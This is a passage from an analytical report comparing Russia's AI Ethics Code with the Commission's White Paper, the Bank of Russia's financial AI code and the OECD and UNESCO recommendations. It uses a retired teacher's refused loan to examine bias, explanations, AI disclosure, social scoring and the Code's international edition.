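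The White Paper's seventh answer attributes AI bias "solely" to training data, which its own evidence contradicts. It cites a UNESCO report that also lists choosing the wrong algorithm and using an algorithm in unsuitable conditions. It also describes a 2019 audit, based on the records of nearly 50,000 people, of an American program that predicted how much medical care patients needed. The developers had used past spending as a measure of need, so patients who had received less care because they were poor seemed to need less, and black patients tended to receive lower risk scores. Better spending records would not have helped, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to measure. A bank could make a similar mistake by training its model to predict profit instead of repayment, since it earns less from customers who take small, short loans.

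The practical advice is sounder. Neznamov's contributors recommend auditing models for bias and report that experts at the AI company DeepMind suggested "counterfactual fairness", a method that tests whether a judgement would change if the person belonged to a different group. The bank could resubmit the teacher's application with her age changed to 40. It would also have to change whatever follows from her age, such as her pension, because the model could otherwise use those details as a proxy for age.

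### Information about the system, but no right to an explanation

To make any of these arguments, the teacher needs to know why the model turned her down. Provision 6.1 recommends giving users reliable information about an AI system, including its acceptable uses, benefits, harms and limits. Under 3.1, AI Actors should ensure that the use of AI systems is transparent. Neither rule covers the reasons for a particular decision. The bank could publish an accurate statement that its model assesses consumer loans and is less reliable for people with short credit histories, without telling the teacher what counted against her.

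The Code gives users no right to an explanation. The teacher may not even count as a "user" of the scoring model, since she only talked to the chatbot.

The White Paper's third answer in effect defends this gap on technical grounds. It says that the more accurately an algorithm works, the harder it is to explain, and that people can understand only "primitive" systems, which "do not work well". It suggests that developers disclose such things as training goals, performance measures and the type of algorithm, depending on the context.

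This is too pessimistic about credit. Lenders have long used scorecards, which add or subtract points for facts such as income and missed payments, so an employee can see which facts lowered an applicant's score the most. Even with a complex model, the bank could change one detail at a time and find, for example, that the teacher would have qualified for half the amount. She would then know what to do next, even without an explanation of the whole model.

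Some regulation already requires models that people can interpret, though for a different purpose. Respondents to the Bank of Russia's survey complained of limits on models that are hard to interpret, including limits on using them to calculate the capital that banks hold against credit risk.

The White Paper is more helpful on credit scoring itself, where a later answer recommends mechanisms for explaining the logic of decisions, as well as expert control. The Bank of Russia made a similar suggestion to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The bank's *Response to Consultation* suggests giving more attention to lenders that explain the logic of AI credit scoring to customers.

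### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Provision 2.5 recommends informing users that they are interacting with an AI system when this affects "human rights and critical areas of people's lives". A bank that uses AI in lending could argue that nobody has a human right to a loan. It could also dispute that lending is a critical area, since the Code doesn't define the term. If "and" means that both parts must apply, most lending falls outside the provision. Treating either part as enough is more sensible, because the recommendation would then at least cover a loan for housing or medical treatment.

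The provision also recommends letting users end the interaction when they wish, but it doesn't recommend offering them a human instead. If the chatbot is the only way to apply for the loan, a user who ends the conversation can't apply.

In its fourth answer, the Commission's White Paper calls disclosing the use of AI "desirable" but adds that a requirement to do so "should not be applied universally". Sometimes users don't care, as with a navigation app, or already know, as with a smart speaker. Drawing attention to AI in a company's production processes could attract attackers without helping customers. In urgent services, such as booking medical appointments, stressing the use of AI could make people distrust a service that would benefit them.

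The point about obvious cases is convincing, and the one about attackers is reasonable for internal systems. The argument from distrust is much weaker. If people would leave once they learned they were dealing with a machine, that fact matters to their decision, and provision 1.2 makes it a duty to preserve their right to choose. A clinic worried about distrust could also offer a human receptionist.

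The same answer is firmer about lying, advising companies not to tell users that a program is a real person and to reply honestly when someone asks. The bank's chatbot may therefore stay silent about what it is until asked, but this can still mislead users who don't suspect it is a program and so have no reason to ask. The contributors describe Jill Watson, an AI teaching assistant at the Georgia Institute of Technology that helped students for about five months without any of them suspecting it was an AI.

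The advice on where to disclose is also inconsistent. The information must be "explicit, clear and obvious", yet the suggested places include the user agreement and the privacy policy, which few customers read. Some experts quoted in the White Paper would go further. Vladislav Arkhipov of St Petersburg State University thinks people should know whenever AI affects their rights and legitimate interests, and that it does so more often than it might seem.

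If a language model also wrote the teacher's refusal letter, the White Paper's answer on labelling (question 22) would be relevant. The White Paper offers no single rule, but calls it unethical to use AI-generated content without an explicit label when the content could mislead people about its origin, especially where the origin matters. An unlabelled letter signed by an invented credit officer would be unethical by that standard. The optional notices under the 2026 AI law wouldn't apply to the letter, because they are for audio and visual material.

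### The Bank of Russia's advice to the same bank

In July 2025 the Bank of Russia sent financial institutions its own ethics code, the *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025). It too is advisory. In the bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), which announced the code, the official Stanislav Korop called soft regulation the most appropriate option for the Russian market at this stage. The teacher would do better under this code on most points.

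| The teacher's question | AI Ethics Code | Bank of Russia's code |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bank tell me that it uses AI? | Recommends this where AI affects human rights and critical areas of life | Recommends this unless the use of AI is obvious |
| Can I deal with an employee instead? | Recommends only a way to end the interaction | Recommends this |
| Can I ask an employee to review the refusal? | Has no such rule, though a person should be able to cancel significant decisions | Recommends this |
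| Can the bank refuse me because of my age? | Treats this as discrimination unless the bank has openly declared the rule | Leaves age off its list of factors to ignore |

The list of factors to ignore covers nationality, language, race, religion, and membership of parties and associations. It is open-ended, so a bank could add age. The Bank of Russia's code mentions age only as a possible vulnerability, which organisations should consider when making financial services more accessible. The code is more useful on unintended bias, because it recommends checking that data on different social groups are complete, current and reliable.

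Under the code, organisations should explain what a client needs to do for the AI to reach a decision on providing a service. That would help the teacher complete her application, but it wouldn't necessarily tell her why she failed. A bank may also withhold the explanation if it has reasonable grounds to think that explaining would make the AI less effective. This is a fair concern where applicants could learn to trick a fraud check, but much less so where the explanation involves facts the bank has verified, such as the size of a pension.

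Banks have more reason to listen to their supervisor than to an industry association, even when both only make recommendations. In November 2025 the Bank of Russia (2025) announced plans to monitor compliance with its code. By May 2026 it was satisfied that the market "already follows" the recommendations (Bank of Russia, *AI in finance*, 2026). It gave no figures, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the interviews in which the largest banks described reviews of scoring decisions as fully automatic. The banks may have changed their procedures since. The central bank plans to compile a collection of best practices with financial institutions in 2026, which could include examples of how they handle a customer's request for a human review.

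## How the Code compares with the OECD and UNESCO texts

The Bank of Russia's code offers the retired teacher more than the AI Ethics Code does, and two international texts would offer her more still. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Both are stronger than the AI Ethics Code on unintended bias, explanations and appeals, but her bank can't sign up to them because only governments can.

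### Who joins each text and who checks

Organisations join the Code, while governments adhere to the OECD Recommendation and, as UNESCO members, adopted the UNESCO Recommendation. None of the three is legally binding. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments and expects adherents to do their best to carry them out. States apply the UNESCO text on a "voluntary" basis, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

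The OECD also calls on all "AI actors" to apply its principles, but the Code uses the term more broadly. The OECD means those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, while the Code also includes anyone whose actions could affect what the system does. Companies that signed the Code agreed to its wording, which they never did with the OECD's. An ethics officer at one of these companies who wants to stop a project may therefore get further by citing the Code, even where its rule is weaker.

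The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report on the Recommendation within five years of the 2024 revision, and at least every ten years after that. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the text. It had proposed the Recommendation, so it was assessing its own work. Outsiders can make their own comparisons using the OECD's public database of national AI policies.

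Under UNESCO's constitution, member states report on what they have done about its recommendations. In *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021) report that, during the drafting of the AI recommendation, experts commented most on monitoring and found the proposed method unclear. The adopted text says states and companies should take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems but, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) pointed out, it still needs further guidance on what those measures are.

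The Code handles complaints better than the OECD and UNESCO texts, because its Commission commits to answering them. Neither of those texts creates a body to hear complaints about a particular company.

### Russia's relation to the two texts

Russia is not a member of the OECD, which ended the country's accession process in February 2022. Non-members can also adhere to the Recommendation, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the principles. Russia does not appear to be one of them.

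As a member of the G20, Russia did support an earlier version of the OECD text. The group's leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it at their Osaka summit in June 2019. That support doesn't extend to what the OECD added in its latest revision, in 2024, such as ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

Russia has a more direct link to UNESCO because it is a member. The 193 member states at the time adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, a month after the Alliance's members signed the Code. Nobody counted votes, so a government could let the text pass despite disliking parts of it. IPS noted that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance that the Recommendation opposes.

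The Commission uses both the OECD and UNESCO texts. Neznamov's White Paper lists them among the materials used for its 42 answers, so a signatory could reasonably cite them when asking the Commission for advice.

### The main differences

| Subject | AI Ethics Code | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and values | Human rights as the greatest value, alongside traditions and culture | Human rights, the rule of law and democratic values | Human rights, dignity, diversity, the environment and peaceful societies |
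| Risk assessment | Recommended | AI actors should manage risks at every stage | States should introduce ethical impact assessments |
| Discrimination | Duty covers only intentional discrimination | Covers equality and harmful bias | AI actors should try to minimise biased results |
| Reasons for a decision | No rule | Plain information "where feasible and useful" | People should have access to reasons when a decision affects their rights |
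| Challenging a decision | A person should be able to cancel significant decisions | People should get the information they need to challenge a harmful result | A member of staff should be able to review and correct the decision |
| Telling users about AI | Recommended where human rights and critical areas of life are at stake | AI actors should make people aware of it, including at work | AI actors should tell users when AI provides a service or helps to |
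| Responsibility | Always lies with a person or legal entity | Depends on each AI actor's role | Always lies with people or existing legal entities |
| Military use | Excluded | No mention | No exclusion |

The texts differ most on explanations. Under the OECD text, the bank should give the teacher plain information about the factors or logic behind the refusal, but only where this is feasible and useful. A bank could argue that its model is too complex. It would find it harder to withhold the information she needs to challenge the refusal, because the OECD qualifies that provision only with a general allowance for context and the state of the art. UNESCO's version is the most practical, since it would let her put her case to a designated employee with the power to correct the decision. Under the Code, the only person she can write to at the bank is the ethics officer, who may not have that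 power.

The Code's non-discrimination duty covers only intentional bias. Under the OECD text, AI actors should manage risks throughout a system's life, including harmful bias, whether or not it is intentional.

UNESCO's text has much more on women than the Code does. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of international AI texts, found that UNESCO, unlike the OECD and the G20, puts gender at the forefront of AI policy. UNESCO says, for example, that AI should not widen the pay gap and that governments should help women and girls take part in developing it. In the Code, sex is just one item in a list of traits. According to Pomozova and Litvak, American and European documents stress inclusivity and gender balance, while Russian and Chinese ones do not. They think the Western pursuit of diversity leaves out diversity of values. That might be an argument against quotas, but it gives little reason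 not to check whether a hiring program underrates women.

The Code also has no provision on jobs. The OECD wants governments to support workers whom AI displaces, and it includes labour rights among the values AI actors should respect. A code for companies can reasonably leave unemployment benefits to the state, but it should cover how employers use AI to monitor their staff.

The Code's no-harm rule covers deliberate damage to the environment, but not the electricity data centres consume. UNESCO's text has a separate policy area for the environment, which the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) summarises as tracking and reducing AI's ecological footprint.

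UNESCO also has a principle of "necessity and proportionality", as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary. An organisation should therefore consider whether it needs AI for a task at all. UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the text as giving societies a basis to "accept or reject" AI technologies. The heading of the Code's fourth chapter comes close by calling for introducing AI where it will benefit people. But the two provisions under that heading contain no test of benefit. They require AI Actors to use systems for their declared purpose and to encourage the development of safe and ethical AI.

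The three texts agree most closely on responsibility. According to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, UNESCO insists that a human being must bear ultimate responsibility and that no AI technology should be given legal personality. The Code doesn't mention legal personality, but its rule against delegating responsibility to AI has much the same effect.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

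The UNESCO Recommendation states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and giving them more or fewer opportunities as a result. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, said in the South China Morning Post article *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights.

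Unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, the Code does not prohibit social scoring. A city that scored its residents could argue that it had respected their rights under the human-centred principle, and the no-harm rule doesn't cover lost opportunities. If the scores used people's social status, the city could cite the Code's exception for openly declared rules.

The Commission has considered the question, though. The tenth answer in Neznamov's White Paper treats the rating itself, rather than the use of AI, as the main ethical issue, and calls that issue "extremely debatable". For a rating to be ethical, it requires public discussion beforehand and transparency about how the system works. It also recommends a legal framework, data protection, regular audits and a right for people to learn and contest their scores. It adds that extending a rating to all areas of life without universal discussion and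 agreement may be unethical.

The answer describes UNESCO's position and the European Union's ban on social scoring, but adopts neither. It is partly right about AI, since a government could rate its citizens with paper files, but AI makes it practical to combine far more information about far more people. The White Paper describes the Chinese system as covering more than a billion people and 160,000 parameters, although one of its experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, says the system is still being tested.

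Public discussion is also a poor safeguard for unpopular minorities. The White Paper cites a 2024 study in which half the respondents in Southeast Asia would at least partly approve of a Chinese-style rating in their own countries, while 15% were against it. Even after an open debate, a majority could choose a system that penalises people for their politics. UNESCO's flat rejection of such systems protects those people better. Some of the White Paper's experts also object to them. One calls Chinese scoring a method of "total control over the population", and another considers such systems unacceptable in Russia.

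The White Paper is further from UNESCO on cameras. Its thirteenth answer accepts AI in mass video surveillance for public safety if the authorities respect human rights and follow the law. Where there is no law, it requires only that people be warned in advance. Cameras searching for a few wanted suspects still have to scan everyone's face, which weakens any argument that such searches are not mass surveillance. The White Paper also cites an OECD report for the view that law-abiding citizens are not in danger, but the detention of journalists in the Moscow metro is good reason to doubt this.

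### Life-and-death decisions and military use

Under the UNESCO text, a human should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, and people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

The Code's closest equivalent to UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions is its rule against transferring responsible moral choice to an AI system. If a hospital let a program decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator, that would plainly conflict with UNESCO's text. Under the Code, the hospital could argue, as a bank might about credit scores, that the program only makes a prediction and that people made the moral choice beforehand.

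Of the three texts, only the Code excludes military systems. The OECD Recommendation does not mention them. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a weapon, but its principles concern economic and social policy, and it has no rules on the use of force. UNESCO's text addresses AI ethics only within the agency's mandate and has no detailed rules on weapons either. However, its sentence on life-and-death decisions makes no exception for armies. Read literally, that sentence applies to a missile that picks its own target, although the words "as a rule" allow exceptions.

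UNESCO's Recommendation aims to stimulate the peaceful use of AI, which isn't the same as opposing every military use. Abramova and colleagues therefore overstate UNESCO's aim when they describe it as promoting the use of AI "solely for peaceful purposes".

### What is distinctive in the Code

The Code's duty to forecast harm to people's cognitive abilities goes further than anything in the other texts. The OECD hopes AI will augment human capabilities and creativity, but has no specific rule against weakening them. Under UNESCO's text, AI in education should support learning without reducing cognitive abilities. The Code's duty applies to every developer, including makers of navigation apps and office assistants. It is vague, but it may be one of the Code's more valuable ideas as people rely on chatbots for more of their thinking.

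The Code's concern for culture is less unusual, since UNESCO's text also protects cultural diversity. But the Code also calls for preserving the traditions and foundations of peoples and social groups. These aims can conflict because diversity may grow when some members of a group change a tradition, while preservation favours the members who want to keep it as it is.

Neither the OECD nor the UNESCO text has a provision on general AI, but the OECD's rule on overriding and shutting down dangerous systems applies to AI of any kind. That rule would probably be more useful in an emergency than the Code's recommendation to cooperate.

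The heading of the Code's Chapter 5 places the interests of AI development above those of competition. The OECD, by contrast, wants governments to adapt their rules to encourage competition as well as innovation, and companies to compete on how trustworthy their AI is. China's AI ethics code, which a government advisory committee published a month before Russia's, bars monopolies, according to Abramova and colleagues.

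The three provisions under the heading are much milder, and all are recommendations. Provision 5.1 actually aims to maintain fair competition by recommending that AI Actors use reliable information and uniform measurements when they compare systems. For example, a company choosing between YandexGPT and GigaChat could trust a comparison more if both developers had run the same tests in the same way. Provision 5.2 covers professional skills, including courses in AI ethics. Provision 5.3 recommends that developers warn each other about critical vulnerabilities, make data more available, ensure that their systems are compatible and help attract investment.

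Some of this cooperation would make AI safer. If Sber found a flaw in an open-source library that Yandex also used, staying silent might embarrass Yandex but would leave its customers exposed. But large companies could also cooperate in ways that shut out small ones, for instance by sharing labelled data only among themselves. Competition law still applies, but they could use the heading as an ethical excuse where the law is unclear. A heading about cooperation between developers would describe the chapter more accurately.

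### The edition for use abroad

The Alliance has published two English versions of the Code. The earlier one, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, keeps the references to Russia. The later international edition replaces them with general wording or leaves them out.

| Subject | Russian original | International edition |
|---|---|---|
| National priorities (2.1 and 4.2) | AI Actors should take them into account | No mention |
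| Legal basis | Russian law, including the Constitution, and state strategies, including the one on national security | AI Actors' own national legislation and international treaties |
| AI Actors | Those involved with AI in Russia or in relation to people there | Those involved with AI anywhere |
| School of AI development (5.3) | A "national" school with national repositories and frameworks | An "international" school with publicly available repositories and international frameworks |
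| Investment (5.3) | From Russian private investors | From private investors |
| Who runs the Commission | The AI Alliance | Left blank |

The name is missing from three AI Alliance copies. The illustrated booklet has an empty space where the name should be, while a plainer copy and another copy of the same text have a line of underscores. The earlier translation and the Russian original both include the Alliance's name.

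The underscores look like blanks to be filled in. The Alliance most likely meant this edition as a template, so that an association in another country could insert its own name and run its own commission. The Alliance may also not have decided who would run an international commission.

Offering the Code as a template for other countries would fit Russian policy. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, report that the national AI strategy, as revised in 2024, includes promoting Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad. Abramova and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the most likely place to start was the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of Russia and four other former Soviet states. Pomozova and Litvak think Russia could offer its standards to countries with similar values, although they call its ethical regulation so far "unimpressive" and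 more reactive than proactive. But those countries would have little reason to adopt a code based on Russia's national security strategy.

The changes also make the Code's requirements depend on the signatory's country. A signatory in Kazakhstan would follow Kazakh law and one in Brazil would follow Brazilian law, so a practice might break the Code's duty to obey the law in one country but not in the other. The Code's scope would vary too, because it covers only questions that national law and international rules do not yet regulate.

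Other differences seem to be matters of translation. In the no-harm rule, the Russian original calls the use of systems capable of purposeful harm *недопустимо*, "unacceptable", while the international edition has "prohibited". The earlier translation changes the recommendation on fair comparisons to something AI Actors "should" do. It also has ethics officers set up internal commissions, whereas in the Russian text the organisation itself may set one up. The Code has no clause on which language version prevails, so a foreign signatory and the Commission could disagree about what the signatory had accepted.
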